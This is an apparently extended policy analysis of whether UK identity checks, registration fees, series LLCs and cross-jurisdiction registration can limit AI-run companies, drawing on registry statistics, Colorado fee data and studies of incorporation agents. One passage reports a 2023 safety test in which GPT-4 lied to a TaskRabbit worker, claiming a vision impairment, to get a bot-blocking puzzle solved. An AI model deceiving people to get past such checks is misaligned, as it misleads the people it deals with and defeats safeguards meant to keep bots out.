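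In the week the checks began, the number of new companies fell to 10,236, which was 38 percent below the week before and 30 percent below an average week, according to Mobunti's *17th to 23rd Nov 2025 Company Formation Statistics* (2025). That week included the busy Monday before the checks began, so the other six days must have been very quiet. Mobunti suspected that the registry was slow to process applications under the new system. At 8:30 on the first morning of the checks, Mobunti had found four new companies, compared with about 800 the day before.

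The gap had narrowed by the middle of December. Mobunti's *Posts from December 2025* (2025) reports 11,563 and 11,653 companies for the two full weeks before Christmas week, about 21 percent below the same average. Some of that shortfall probably reflects the time of year, and founders had registered some of the missing companies early. Weekly counts alone are not enough to tell how many companies were never formed because of the checks.

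### The official figures

Quarterly totals are less distorted by the rush, because the busy weeks before November 18 and the quiet weeks after it fall in the same quarter. The table shows the official totals alongside the change in a separate count from the *New Startup Index H1 2026*, which the bank NatWest and the data company Beauhurst compile from the same public records.

| Quarter | New companies, official count | Change on a year earlier | Change in NatWest and Beauhurst's count |
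|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 184,888 | Up 2.0% | Up about 2% |
| January–March 2026 | 204,612 | Down 3.1% | Down about 3% |
| April–June 2026 | 192,287 | Down about 8.3% | Down about 8% |

The first figure, from Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK October to December 2025* (2026), could still be consistent with a 30 percent fall, because the checks applied for only 44 of that quarter's 92 days. If founders registered 12,500 companies per week from November 18 onward, they must have registered about 15,500 per week before that date to reach the official total.

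The comparison with late 2024 also makes the checks look less harmful, because that was a weak quarter for new businesses. The UK's statistics office, ONS, counts businesses when they enter the tax system, usually by registering for sales tax or payroll tax. Its count for October to December 2024 was the lowest since the series began in 2017. A year later that count had risen by 10 percent, while the number of new companies had risen by only 2 percent. The number of new companies also fell by 14.4 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. In the three previous years, that fall was between 2 and 5 percent, according to NatWest and Beauhurst. This suggests that the checks, or the expectation of them, reduced the number of new companies in the UK at the end of 2025.

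The next quarter's figures point the other way. The number of new companies fell by 3.1 percent (Companies House, *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026*, 2026), while the number of new businesses in the tax system fell by 8.0 percent (ONS, *Business demography, quarterly, UK*, 2026). If the checks had still been reducing the number of new companies, it should have fallen by more than the number of new businesses, but it fell by less. The comparison is rough because many businesses appear in both counts, and a company that never trades may appear only in the Companies House count.

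The largest fall, about 8.3 percent, came in April to June. Companies House changed the format of its statistics for that release, so that the companies added and removed each month now add up to the change in the size of the register. The new format probably doesn't explain the fall, since NatWest and Beauhurst found nearly the same fall in their own count. Even so, founders registered about 14,800 companies a week that spring, well above December's level.

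### How much of the fall did the checks cause?

Costs also rose in the same months. Companies House doubled its incorporation fee on February 1, and NatWest and Beauhurst point to a higher tax on dividends and a higher minimum wage from April. They think the checks contributed more to the slowdown than the fee did, but they do not test this. They also say it is unclear whether fewer people are starting businesses or more are trading without a company.

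The timing fits the other causes better. Identity checks should deter people as much in January as in May, but the fall was much larger in the later quarter, after the fee and tax changes. If anything, the effect of the checks should fade, since people who have already verified their identity for one company face almost no extra work for the next.

A fall in the number of new companies after the checks began could have other causes. According to a mortgage broker's counts, reported in Landlord Knowledge's *Cyborg Finance*, the number of new property companies rose 1 percent in the first three months of 2026, when the checks already applied to every founder, then fell 22.8 percent in July to September and 25.4 percent in October. Landlord Knowledge links the fall to planned tax rises and mortgage costs. A large fall in Companies House's own July to September figures, scheduled for October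 29, 2026, would therefore not by itself be evidence that the checks were working.

Over the three quarters in the table, the UK gained about 3.4 percent fewer companies than a year earlier. This fall reflects all causes, and the identity checks probably account for part of it, mainly in the last weeks of 2025. The figures are consistent with a lasting fall of a few percent or with no lasting fall, but not with a lasting fall of 30 percent.

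### The first year of enforcement

By November 11, 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met the verification requirements tied to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4 percent were in a compliance or enforcement process, according to ABC Money. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, which are roles rather than people, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data.

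ABC Money also reports that Companies House prevented more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations between April and October 2026. That is roughly 0.6 percent of the about 449,000 companies that founders would have registered in those seven months at the April to June rate. The registry attributes the blocked applications to "enhanced detection", which may include more than identity checks. It was already turning away suspicious filings before the checks began, and its *Then and now* (2025) counts more than 10,200 rejected applications in the year to March 2025. These figures leave out people who never applied because they knew they would fail, and that group could be larger.

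Penalties have been light so far. The Insolvency Service, a government agency that prosecutes company offenses, won its first three convictions for identity verification offenses on September 16, 2026. Two directors had continued to act without verifying their identities, and a third had verified but did nothing to stop a colleague who had not. The court fined them between £80 and £307, plus costs. Courts have also convicted 131 defendants of failing to file confirmation statements, with unverified identity as an aggravating factor, and fined them £32,745 in total, or about £250 each.

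An unverified director's contracts and other business are generally still valid, according to Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026). A company could therefore trade for months before the missed check had any consequences, as happened in one of the September cases, where the director verified about nine months late.

### One check can serve many companies

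Let V be the cost of verifying one person, and n the number of companies she serves. The check then adds V/n to the cost of each company. Taking V as ten minutes of her time:

| Companies served by one person (n) | Time added per company (V/n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 1 minute |
| 100 | 6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.6 seconds |

She also has to supply her code and a statement for each role, and this work per company does not shrink as n grows. But AI agents already do this kind of clerical work. Companies House tells people to keep the code secure, but says they may need to share it with people they trust to file for them. The designer could presumably give hers to an AI agent, which could then prepare one company after another while she did something else.

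The UK sets no general limit on how many companies one person can direct. Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* describes official guidance that tells people who direct several companies how to reuse their identity verification code. Maples tells its clients that they can use the same code for future appointments. Even the busiest nominee directors LoPucki described would each need to pass the identity check only once.

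Some countries limit how many companies one person can direct. India generally allows 20 and Ireland 25, with exceptions. The limits don't apply to ownership, so one owner can still have more companies if she finds other people to direct them.

With a cap of k companies per person, a founder who wanted N companies would need at least N/k people. If the cap were 25, a thousand companies would need 40 people. Verifying all 40 would take less than seven hours, so the checks would still be a small burden. The main expense would be finding 40 people willing to lend their names. If each charged a fee w, the cost per company would be (V + w)/k. At an invented fee of £500, each company would cost £20 plus a few seconds of checking, which would matter for an untested idea but not for a profitable business.

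Without a cap, the founder has no need for hired names at all unless she wants to hide.

### Hired fronts

Identity checks work best against fictitious people. In one set of cases in 2024, Companies House removed 965 companies that copied restaurants, along with 2,895 fraudulent appointments. Under the new rules, whoever was behind them would have had to use real people, produce convincing forgeries, or appoint the same person repeatedly.

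Some evidence suggests that the checks have exposed invented directors in older companies. Realtid's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* ("Donald Duck on the board"), a Swedish news report, describes an analysis of about 3 million active private companies by the software company Shareflo. The Financial Times reviewed the analysis. On September 1, 2026, 56,710 of these companies were between one and twelve months late with their confirmation statement, 139 percent more than a year before. Just under 39,000 of them were still late on September 19. In 5,321 of those, the directors had verified their identity for other companies. The remaining 33,675, about 1.1 percent of the companies examined, had no such sign of a real director.

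Shareflo thinks some of these directors cannot verify their identities because they are not who they claim to be. That is plausible, but a late form is only indirect evidence of a false identity. Some owners will have abandoned their companies or ignored the letters, and others may have decided that a dormant company was not worth the trouble of verifying.

A real person who lends their name, like the student paid to pose as an owner, is much harder to catch. Sumsub, which has a commercial interest in stricter checks, names paid directors as a gap in the reforms. Realtid reports that front directors are also a recurring problem in Sweden, where known fronts have reappeared in companies that go bankrupt. The founder of a British company can look for such people in almost any country, because the British registry accepts biometric passports from every country.

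Software could in principle do the hiring. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4, with help from researchers, asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. That task was much simpler than recruiting a company director, who takes on legal duties and may ask more questions. There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent recruiting a stranger to front a company without a human behind the plan. The closest commercial arrangement is Clawprint's, but its human sponsors take part openly.

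### False identities made with AI

Most of the UK checks take place remotely, which a forger with AI tools could exploit. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House claims early success in IDV process, corporate records cleanup* reports that the checks compare a selfie with an identity document, unless an authorized firm sees the person face to face or by video call. Richard Thornton, the founder of Shareflo, supports the checks but warns that identity documents are becoming easier to forge. A video call may also add less protection than it once did, since AI can produce convincing moving faces.

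It is unclear how often forgeries get through. The registry's one-year figures count corrected records and blocked filings but not false identities that passed, which would appear as verified people. The 88.1 percent compliance rate therefore measures the share of companies that have completed the process, including any that gave false information.

Forgery is also harder at some steps than at others. Maples says its system reads the biometric data in a passport and checks that the photo is a live one rather than a copy. A picture of a false passport would not pass such a check, though a stolen genuine passport might. Forgery appeals mainly to people who need to stay hidden. A founder who only wants many companies has little reason to forge a passport, because her own works for all of them and carries no risk of prison.

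V/n also applies to forgeries. A forger can reuse a false identity that passes until somebody notices, so even if few forgeries passed, the checks would give little protection without a limit on companies per person. However, reuse creates a pattern, and a registry that looked for unusual clusters of companies would be more likely to find a false identity attached to five hundred companies than one attached to a single company.

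### The case for checking anyway

The UK had good reasons for the checks that have little to do with how many companies are founded. In *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption says the register once listed directors named Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, and argues that the failure to verify names helped fraudsters hide. It also stresses that the new powers will achieve little unless officials use them. Companies House estimates that the greater transparency of a fully verified register would be worth between £210 million and £400 million a year.

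For AI-run firms, the main benefit of identity checks is that they give the authorities a human to question. If an AI system running a British company sells a dangerous product, investigators can start with a director whose identity has been verified. She may say that she never looked at what the software did, but she can't easily deny that she agreed to be a director. The September prosecutions are a modest precedent, since the court convicted a verified director for letting an unverified colleague continue as a director. Parliament could impose a similar duty on directors who leave decisions to software, though the current offense concerns only identity.

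People might refuse to front a company once they understood that they could be held responsible for it. That would raise w, the price of hiring someone to front a company, more than it would raise V. Fines of a few hundred pounds are unlikely to raise w much, but disqualification from serving as a director or personal liability for a company's frauds might.

The checks also make it possible to trace one person's roles across companies, which a register of names alone cannot do. If the designer honestly registered a hundred British companies, her code would connect her roles in all of them to one verified person. Companies House could use that link to scrutinize people with unusually many companies, or to enforce a cap if Parliament ever set one.

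## How far could registration fees slow the founding of AI-run firms?

Registration fees could deter some of the cheapest AI-run firms, but current fees are far too low to offset a large fall in the other costs of starting a business. A fee high enough to do so would be thousands of dollars and would also deter many human founders. Unlike an identity check, a fee is as much of a burden for a founder's hundredth company as for her first, but she can avoid paying most of these fees by running many businesses inside one company.

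### What registration costs

The table gives the basic charges for an ordinary small company that files online.

| Place | To form the company | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming LLC | $100 | $60, or 0.02% of assets in the state if that is more |
| Delaware LLC | $110 | $400 |
| California LLC | $70 | At least $800 in tax, plus a $20 filing every two years |
| UK company before February 2026 | £50 | £34 |
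| UK company since February 2026 | £100 | £50 |

The $110 consists of a filing fee and a municipality fee, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026). Delaware's annual tax was $300 until this year. The increase applies to 2026, and companies will first pay it in 2027, according to Capitol Services' *Delaware Fee and Annual Tax Changes*. The UK's formation fee has risen faster, growing more than eightfold in under two years. It was £12 until May 2024, according to SME Web's *Companies House to double incorporation fee from £50 to £100*.

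For a company that lasts, the annual charge usually matters more than the formation fee. Five annual payments of Delaware's $400 LLC charge, discounted at 10 percent a year, are worth about $1,516 at formation. The same calculation gives about $227 for Wyoming's minimum charge and about $3,030 for California's tax.

### When is another firm worth founding?

Suppose the designer in Ohio is deciding whether to start another firm. Let E be the value she expects from it before set-up costs and state charges, c her other set-up costs, F the formation fee and y the annual charge. If she expects the firm to last T years and discounts the future at a rate r, she should found it if:

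E > c + F + y/(1 + r) + y/(1 + r)² + … + y/(1 + r)^T

Suppose a founder pays a formation fee of $100, ignoring annual charges. If her other costs are $5,000, doubling the fee raises her total cost from $5,100 to $5,200, or by 2 percent. If AI has cut those other costs to $20, doubling the fee raises the total from $120 to $220, or by 83 percent. She would hardly notice the increase in the first case, but it could easily stop her from founding the firm in the second.

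The number of firms the higher fee prevents depends on how many ideas are worth pursuing at each cost. Suppose that foundings vary inversely with total cost, so that halving the cost doubles them. The fall in c cuts the total cost from $5,100 to $120 and so multiplies foundings by 42.5. Doubling the fee to $200 then reduces foundings by about 45 percent, but founders still create about 23 times as many firms as before c fell. The state would have to charge $5,080 to bring foundings back to their original number.

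The inverse rule is an assumption, and nobody knows how many ideas are worth $220 but not $5,100. If foundings instead varied inversely with the square root of cost, doubling the fee would cut them by 26 percent and leave them at 4.8 times the original number. The $5,080 figure is more robust because it holds under any rule in which foundings depend only on total cost and fall as it rises.

A cost of $20 is also too low for a founder who needs help with registration. LLC University's *How much does an LLC cost in Wyoming?* puts the price of a registered agent at up to $125 a year. Adding $125 to c would bring the total to $245, and doubling the fee would then raise that total by 41 percent. The AI formation services described earlier mostly charge more than this. But their prices could fall, and a founder with an address in the state can generally act as her own agent.

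### What happens when the market fills up

The calculation so far ignores competition. A thousand firms selling the same software subscription would leave little profit for the next one, so E should fall as the market fills. Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies how populations of organizations grow and shrink, has a standard model of this process called density dependence. Sociologist Michael Hannan proposed it in the 1980s, and researchers have fitted it to breweries, newspapers and labor unions, among others. In one common form, the founding rate is:

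λ(N) = λ₀ exp(αN − βN²)

Here N is the number of existing organizations of one kind, and λ₀ is the founding rate when there are none. The α term represents growing acceptance, since each additional firm of a new kind makes customers, lenders and suppliers more willing to deal with the next. The β term represents competition, which is weak at first but grows with the square of N. The founding rate therefore rises until N reaches α/(2β), then falls.

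A registration fee makes fewer business ideas worth pursuing at any given level of competition, so it lowers λ₀. This reduces the founding rate by the same proportion at every N, the number of firms, so the rate still peaks at the same N. The fee doesn't cap N, which keeps growing until closures match foundings.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A tenth of firms close each year. α is 0.002 and β is 0.000001, so the founding rate peaks when there are 1,000 firms. λ₀ is 200 a year in the original case and varies inversely with total cost. The last column removes the α and β terms, so existing firms have no effect on the founding of new ones.

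| Other costs and fee | λ₀ | Firms at which N settles | The same without α and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = $5,000, F = $100 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| c = $20, F = $100 | 8,500 | About 3,080 | 85,000 |
| c = $20, F = $200 | About 4,640 | About 2,940 | About 46,400 |

Where competition is strong, doubling the fee reduces the number of firms by less than 5 percent, because each founding it prevents leaves more room for another firm. Without competition to limit their number, doubling the fee reduces it by 45 percent, but this still leaves 23 times as many firms as under strong competition.

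AI-run firms may be closer to the second case than breweries were. A firm that costs almost nothing to run can survive on very few sales, which would make β smaller, and software can enter thousands of small markets at once. If so, fees would have more effect than the middle column suggests, but any further fall in c would also have more effect.

### Colorado's one-dollar companies

Colorado provides the most useful test of a sudden fee change. From July 1, 2022, a $49 state credit cut the fee for founding an LLC from $50 to $1. The legislature set aside $8.435 million for this and a smaller discount on trade names. By May 19, 2023, founders had registered more than 155,000 LLCs and the money was almost gone, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Business Fee Relief Act Saves Business Owners $8.435 Million* (2023).

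| Quarter | LLC fee | New filings, all kinds of entity | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | $1 | 55,787 | Up 27.6% |
| July–September 2023 | $50 | 43,902 | Up 0.6% |
| October–December 2023 | $50 | About 41,000 | Down 16% |
| January–March 2024 | $50 | About 45,100 | Down 19.2% |
| April–June 2024 | $50 | About 43,000 | Down 21.7% |

The fee appeared to have a large effect. Filings fell by 20 percent in the first full quarter after the discount ended, and the Colorado Secretary of State's *Quarterly Business & Economic Indicators* (2023) said the discount had probably contributed to the earlier surge. Brian Lewandowski, the University of Colorado economist who analyzes the filings, told The Colorado Sun that the drop in spring 2024 was the sharpest since his group began tracking filings in 2005.

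However, Colorado had slightly more filings in the third quarter of 2023, when the fee was $50, than in the same quarter of 2022, when it was $1. CPR News' *Fewer new businesses in Colorado* (2024) also mentions high interest rates as a possible cause of the later decline. Filings have since recovered, with no reported return of the discount. Axios' *Colorado's business growth marred by fraud* (2024) gives the fee as $50 in December 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, Colorado had more than 64,000 new filings, well above the peak under the $1 fee, according to Colorado Politics' *Signals mixed for Colorado economy halfway through 2026* (2026).

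Colorado Politics' *Colorado sees surge in new business filings* (2026) reports that Lewandowski found an earlier part of that surge hard to explain, because founders do not tell the state why they are starting a business. AI could be one reason, but the filings do not show whether it is.

Colorado's LLC filings rose by 38.7 percent in the year to early 2023. Under the inverse rule, saving $49 would increase foundings by about 1 percent if founders had $5,000 of other costs. For the fee to explain the whole rise, those other costs (c) would have to be only about $126. Either other causes explain most of the rise, or many of the new LLCs cost their founders very little beyond the paperwork.

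### One address, nearly 16,000 companies

Many of them did cost very little. The Colorado Attorney General's *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2024) alleged that one man and his associates had formed 15,821 LLCs between February 2022 and August 2023, all using the address of one townhouse without the consent of its owner and occupant. They formed 15,631 of these while the discount was available, about a tenth of all the LLCs registered under it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser cracks down on bogus business filings* (2024) later gave a slightly lower figure, 15,433.

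These filings are the best available evidence of how a bulk founder responds to fees. Based on the complaint's figures, the group formed about 1,460 companies a month at $1 and about 24 a month at $50. Registering the discounted companies at the full fee would have cost about $780,000 instead of less than $16,000. The comparison has two weaknesses. Officials noticed the pattern on May 10, 2023, shortly before the discount ended, so fear of being caught may explain some of the later drop. The group may also have delayed filings in early 2022 to wait for the lower fee.

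The companies were apparently registered for resale. The Colorado Sun (2024) found a linked business offering nearly a dozen Colorado shelf companies, many of them at the same address, for $10,349 to $15,974 each. One sale at those prices would cover the ordinary $50 fee for more than two hundred companies. The fee could still matter, because a seller with 15,000 companies would probably never sell most of them. A founder who launched thousands of AI-run firms hoping that a few would succeed would face the same calculation.

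The filer denied wrongdoing and said his registered agent had moved without telling him. In the settlement, he agreed to dissolve the companies and pay $75,000, less than $5 per company. Colorado attributed the many misspellings of his name to thousands of hurried entries, so people seem to have typed the forms. An AI agent could do that work faster and with fewer mistakes.

Restoring the $50 fee did not end false filings. Axios reports that by December 2024 the state had received more than 3,100 complaints of fraudulent registrations, had processed 1,703 of them, and had found the registration bogus in 1,300.

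### Other fee changes

California offered a much larger discount. It normally charges an LLC at least $800 in tax every year, but it waived the first year's tax for LLCs formed from 2021 through 2023. The waiver is a poor test of how founders respond, because it began during a nationwide surge in new businesses after the first pandemic lockdowns. It also covered only one year, so a founder who expected her firm to last still faced most of the cost. Comparing LLC filings in early 2024, just after the waiver ended, with those in neighboring states would be a better test.

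Small increases in annual charges seem to have had little effect. Delaware House Democrats, arguing for this year's increase, said the state had recorded no decrease in LLC formations after it last raised the tax in 2014. They had an interest in that conclusion, and formations might have grown faster without the increase. The UK evidence is also limited, because the rise to £100 came less than three months after identity checks began.

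None of these governments was trying to reduce the number of companies. The sponsors of Delaware's new charges expected them to raise about $150 million a year, which would not happen if many companies closed or went elsewhere.

### Could a different kind of charge work better?

An annual charge discourages founding and gives owners a reason to close companies they no longer use. In the density model, it lowers λ₀ and raises the rate of closure. It is weaker against a founder who plans to abandon most of her companies, because the company owes the tax and may have no money. Feldman's *Delaware Annual Tax is Due June 1* reports that a Delaware LLC in arrears cannot bring a lawsuit in the state's courts, but this matters little to a founder whose experiment has failed. Closing the company properly costs $220 plus any tax due, so an honest founder who tested an idea for less than a year would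 pay about $730 in total. A state could keep founders from avoiding the first year's tax by collecting it at formation.

A minimum capital rule requires owners to put a minimum amount of money into the company. Germany requires €25,000 for a GmbH, half of it before registration. The owner does not lose the money, so the rule may cost almost nothing to a business that needs equipment. But a founder who wants a hundred firms and needs only $20 for each would have to find $1 million under a $10,000 minimum, although she might move the same $10,000 from one company to the next unless the law required it to stay. Capital also gives creditors something to claim, which a fee paid to the state does not.

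A charge that rises with each company a person owns would target bulk founders most directly. Suppose the first company costs $100, the second $200 and the hundredth $10,000. A founder of one company would pay no more than Delaware charges now, but a founder of a hundred would pay $505,000 in total. There is precedent for charging by number, since Delaware already bills one kind of partnership $300 a year for each partner, up to a maximum. But like a limit on companies per person, the charge would work only if the registry knew who owned each company, and founders could avoid it by hiring nominees.

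If the designer hired 24 nominees at $500 each and put four companies in each name, including her own, she would pay $25,000 in charges and $12,000 to the nominees. That averages $370 per company instead of $5,050. The price of a willing nominee therefore limits how much the state can charge, unless officials can tell who really owns the companies.

### The burden on human founders

The $5,080 fee would bring the cheapest AI-run firms back to their original number, but people opening businesses such as cafés would have to pay it too. For a firm with $5,000 of other costs, the fee would raise the total cost to $10,080. Under the inverse rule, foundings of those firms would fall by almost half.

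A flat registration fee would be hardest on people with little money. Colorado's Secretary of State, Jena Griswold, suggested that some recent founders were trying to supplement wages that no longer covered their costs. A fee of thousands of dollars would stop many of them, while a well-funded operator could pay it for any firm with a reasonable chance of success. A state could charge only AI-run firms, but it would then rely on owners to disclose that AI runs their firms, and few would do so if it meant paying $5,000. A fee that starts low and rises with each additional company would not depend on that disclosure, and it would spare most people the higher charges because they need only one company.

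### Avoiding a fee on each company

A founder pays a separate registration fee for each business only if she gives each its own legal entity. She could instead have one LLC run a hundred online shops under different names, with a different AI agent managing each. The LLC would still protect her house and savings, but the shops would share one set of debts. If one sold a dangerous toy, a customer injured by it could claim the assets of the other ninety-nine.

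A series LLC can keep the shops' debts apart because it is a single LLC divided into units called series, each with its own property and debts. Delaware has two kinds of series. A registered series files its own certificate with the state and pays its own annual tax. A protected series exists under the LLC's operating agreement and needs no separate filing, and Delaware's fee schedule has no charge for creating one. The table shows what a hundred businesses would cost in Delaware.

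| Structure | To form | Each year | Protection the founder gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 LLCs | $11,000 | $40,000 | None |
| One LLC with 100 registered series | $11,110 | $10,400 | Some certainty that courts will keep the debts separate |
| One LLC with 100 protected series | $110 | $400 | The same, with no state certificate for each unit |
| One LLC with 100 businesses | $110 | $400 | Protection of each business from the others' debts |
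| No company | $0 | $0 | That protection, and protection of the owner's own assets |

The protected series is the most serious gap in a per-company fee, because it costs no more than a single LLC and still offers some separation. That separation holds only if the LLC's certificate gives notice of it and the founder keeps records showing which series owns what. Courts in states without similar laws might not respect it. Banks and large customers may also hesitate to deal with a series that has no entry of its own in the state's records. These drawbacks would matter to a large business but probably not to a shop that sells digital templates.

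A state could close the gap by charging for every series. The Wyoming Secretary of State lists a fee of $10 per series, compared with $100 for an LLC. Raising the series fee to $100 would remove most of the saving on formation, although the founder could go back to running everything through one ordinary LLC.

A founder could also skip registration and trade as a sole proprietor, though she may need a license or a registered trade name. Two people who go into business together for profit usually become general partners, whether they meant to or not, and each is liable for all of the firm's debts. An AI agent could run an unregistered business in the human owner's name, using her bank account, but an AI-run firm with no human owner doesn't have this option.

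A high fee could do some good if it led owners to trade without a company, because full personal liability should make them more careful about what their software does. But liability is a weak deterrent for people with few assets. If many of them avoided the fee this way, the state would count fewer new entities while the number of AI-run firms stayed much the same, and customers would find it harder to learn who was behind those firms.

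## Can AI-run firms escape strict rules by registering elsewhere?

An AI-run firm can often avoid one place's formation rules by registering in another, because a company formed in one US state or country can usually do business in the rest. A state that adopted strict formation rules on its own would therefore probably lose registrations without much reducing the number of AI-run firms operating there. AI-run firms have much more trouble avoiding the rules of the places where they own land or keep their money.

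### Which place's law applies?

If Ohio required every LLC to have a human in control, the designer could form her company in Delaware and keep working from home in Ohio. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law would govern who may own and manage the company. Ohio law would still apply to most of what the company did there, such as hiring staff or selling to customers.

She would normally have to register the LLC in Ohio as a "foreign" company, a term US states also use for companies from other states. LoPucki reports that states require a foreign corporation to identify itself, appoint a local agent to receive lawsuits, and pay a fee close to the cost of forming a company there. But states generally accept the ownership and management rules of the place where the corporation was formed.

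A few places make exceptions, including California, which applies some of its own corporate law to companies based mainly in the state. LoPucki thinks this would not hinder software, because the law covers matters such as shareholder meetings and the election of directors, which don't matter if everyone involved follows a program. California could try to add a rule on human control, but it is unclear whether the US Constitution would allow it. Delaware's Supreme Court has held that the Constitution requires states to respect the internal affairs doctrine, and LoPucki thinks the US Supreme Court has come close to saying the same.

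Several European countries have traditionally followed the "real seat" doctrine, under which a company must incorporate in the country where it has its central management. A country that applies the doctrine can treat a company that is managed there but was formed elsewhere as if it had never been incorporated.

The EU's Court of Justice greatly weakened this doctrine for companies formed in the EU. In *Centros* (1999), the owners of a British company wanted to run their whole business in Denmark, which had a stricter minimum capital rule than Britain. The court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch, even though the owners had chosen Britain to avoid the Danish rule. In 2008, Germany introduced a version of the GmbH that can start with one euro of capital.

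*Centros* does not protect companies from outside the EU, including British companies since Brexit. LoPucki says a Delaware company can probably still operate from Germany because of a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States.

### Moving a company that already exists

LoPucki describes four ways for a company to change its place of registration. None of them requires it to move its property or staff.

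| Method | What happens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of assets | The company forms a second one elsewhere, transfers its property to it and dissolves | Possible tax bills, and some property is slow or costly to transfer |
| Merger | The company forms a second one elsewhere and merges into it | Both places must allow it |
| Conversion | The company registers elsewhere and remains the same legal entity | Both places must allow it |
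| Domestication | A company from abroad becomes a Delaware or Nevada company but also continues under its original law | Open only to non-US companies |

The last method lets a company register in Delaware while keeping its registration in its original country. If that country became hostile, the company could give up its registration there and continue under Delaware law.

LoPucki checked the first three methods in the eight foreign jurisdictions he had surveyed on software control of companies. Six let companies both enter and leave by at least one method, and China and Japan allowed none. Some of these rules have changed since 2018, and Britain has left the EU's system for cross-border mergers.

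The first choice of where to register affects the founding rate more than later migration does, because a founder who dislikes Ohio's rules can form her company in Delaware from the start. Migration becomes more important when a state tightens its rules after a firm has registered. For instance, a Wyoming DAO that no human controlled might convert into another state's LLC before anyone asked a court to dissolve it.

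### The competition for registrations

LoPucki argues that a government that restricts algorithmic entities will mostly lose business to other governments. States and countries earn money by registering companies, and founders prefer fewer restrictions and can avoid an unwelcome rule by buying a company elsewhere. He expects rules against algorithmic entities to fail until "substantially all jurisdictions" adopt them. Bayern had suggested that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked software-controlled companies. LoPucki replies that competition makes such amendments politically unlikely, and that they would be ineffective if only a few states passed them.

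Taxes and fees on business entities matter at least to Delaware, which collects well over $1 billion a year from them. At current rates, an LLC pays Delaware $2,110 for its formation fee and five annual payments. The minimum in Wyoming is $400. A rule that drove away ten thousand such companies would cost Delaware about $21 million and Wyoming about $4 million, not counting lost income for local lawyers and registered agents.

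A state that required each company to have a human in control would lose revenue only if the requirement deterred founders. Most founders have an owner they are willing to name, and many choose Delaware for its courts and familiar law, so the requirement might cost Delaware very little.

There is also good evidence that governments sometimes tighten their rules despite the revenue. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) uses a database of financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. In 2000, most offshore centers, small places that specialize in serving foreign companies and investors, had weaker rules than the large economies. By 2015, many had stricter rules on paper than most of the large economies. The paper concludes that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has disproved the 1990s fear that a race to the bottom was unavoidable.

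Stricter rules did not empty these registries either. In *Mapping the global geography of shell companies*, Aliprandi, Busschots and Oliveira still find extremely high numbers of companies per adult in the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands. Those numbers don't show how many more companies would have registered under weaker rules, but they are evidence against the claim that a registry must be lax to survive.

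LoPucki's argument still holds in a narrower form. The offshore centers tightened their rules because large countries and international organizations pressured them. Nobody can easily put the same pressure on the United States, which has since exempted its own companies from ownership reporting. A founder who wants a lightly regulated company may therefore no longer need to register it offshore.

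### Asking 3,773 agents for an untraceable company

Strict rules also have little effect if the firms that form companies ignore them. International standards require these firms, known as incorporation agents, to identify the people behind the companies they form. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested compliance by posing as 21 invented consultants. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each email said that the consultant wanted a company to save tax, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential, and asked for the price and what identity documents the agent needed.

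The researchers randomly varied the customer's background. Some customers came from rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway. Others claimed to work in government procurement in West Africa or Central Asia, which should have suggested a risk of bribery. A third group came from countries associated with terrorism and said they worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.

The agents did not ask for certified identity documents in 48 percent of their replies, and did not ask for any identity documents in 22 percent. These percentages exclude the many agents who never answered. Of all the emails sent, 8.4 percent led to an offer of a company without identity documents, so a customer would need to approach about twelve agents on average to find one, and an AI agent could do that in seconds.

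| | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that received no reply | 77.3% | 49.3% |
| Replies that asked for no identity documents | 41.5% | 16.5% |
| Approaches needed, low-risk customer | 9 | 11.5 |
| Approaches needed, corruption risk | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Approaches needed, terrorism risk | 17.4 | 18.5 |

Agents were more careful with customers who might have been financing terrorism, but they treated customers who posed a corruption risk much like ordinary ones. Telling agents about the international standards made no difference, but mentioning the US tax authority made American agents somewhat more careful.

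The EastAfrican's *Kenya the easiest place to set up a shell company* ranks the United States second to Kenya. The American ranking covers incorporation services but not law firms, which rarely replied. Only 10 of the 1,722 approaches in the American sample led to a demand for notarized documents. LoPucki cites an analysis of the same research that found Delaware to be the least compliant state.

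Agents in the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Jersey did much better than those in most rich countries. Cost does not seem to explain the difference. The Century Foundation's *Global Shell Seekers* points out that Albania, which has about a tenth of the United States' income per person, ranked 31 places above it.

The experiment measured what agents offered by email, and some might have asked for documents before taking payment. In an earlier, smaller test that LoPucki describes, Sharman actually bought a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, then opened an account for it online at one of the five largest US banks. Neither the agent nor the bank asked for more than a scan of his driver's license, which showed an old address.

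### Have agents become stricter since?

In later rounds in 2020 and 2021, the researchers made 5,400 approaches to a pool of more than 6,000 agents. Gullo and her coauthors reported preliminary results showing no improvement over the previous decade, and perhaps a decline, even though countries had adopted stricter rules in the meantime.

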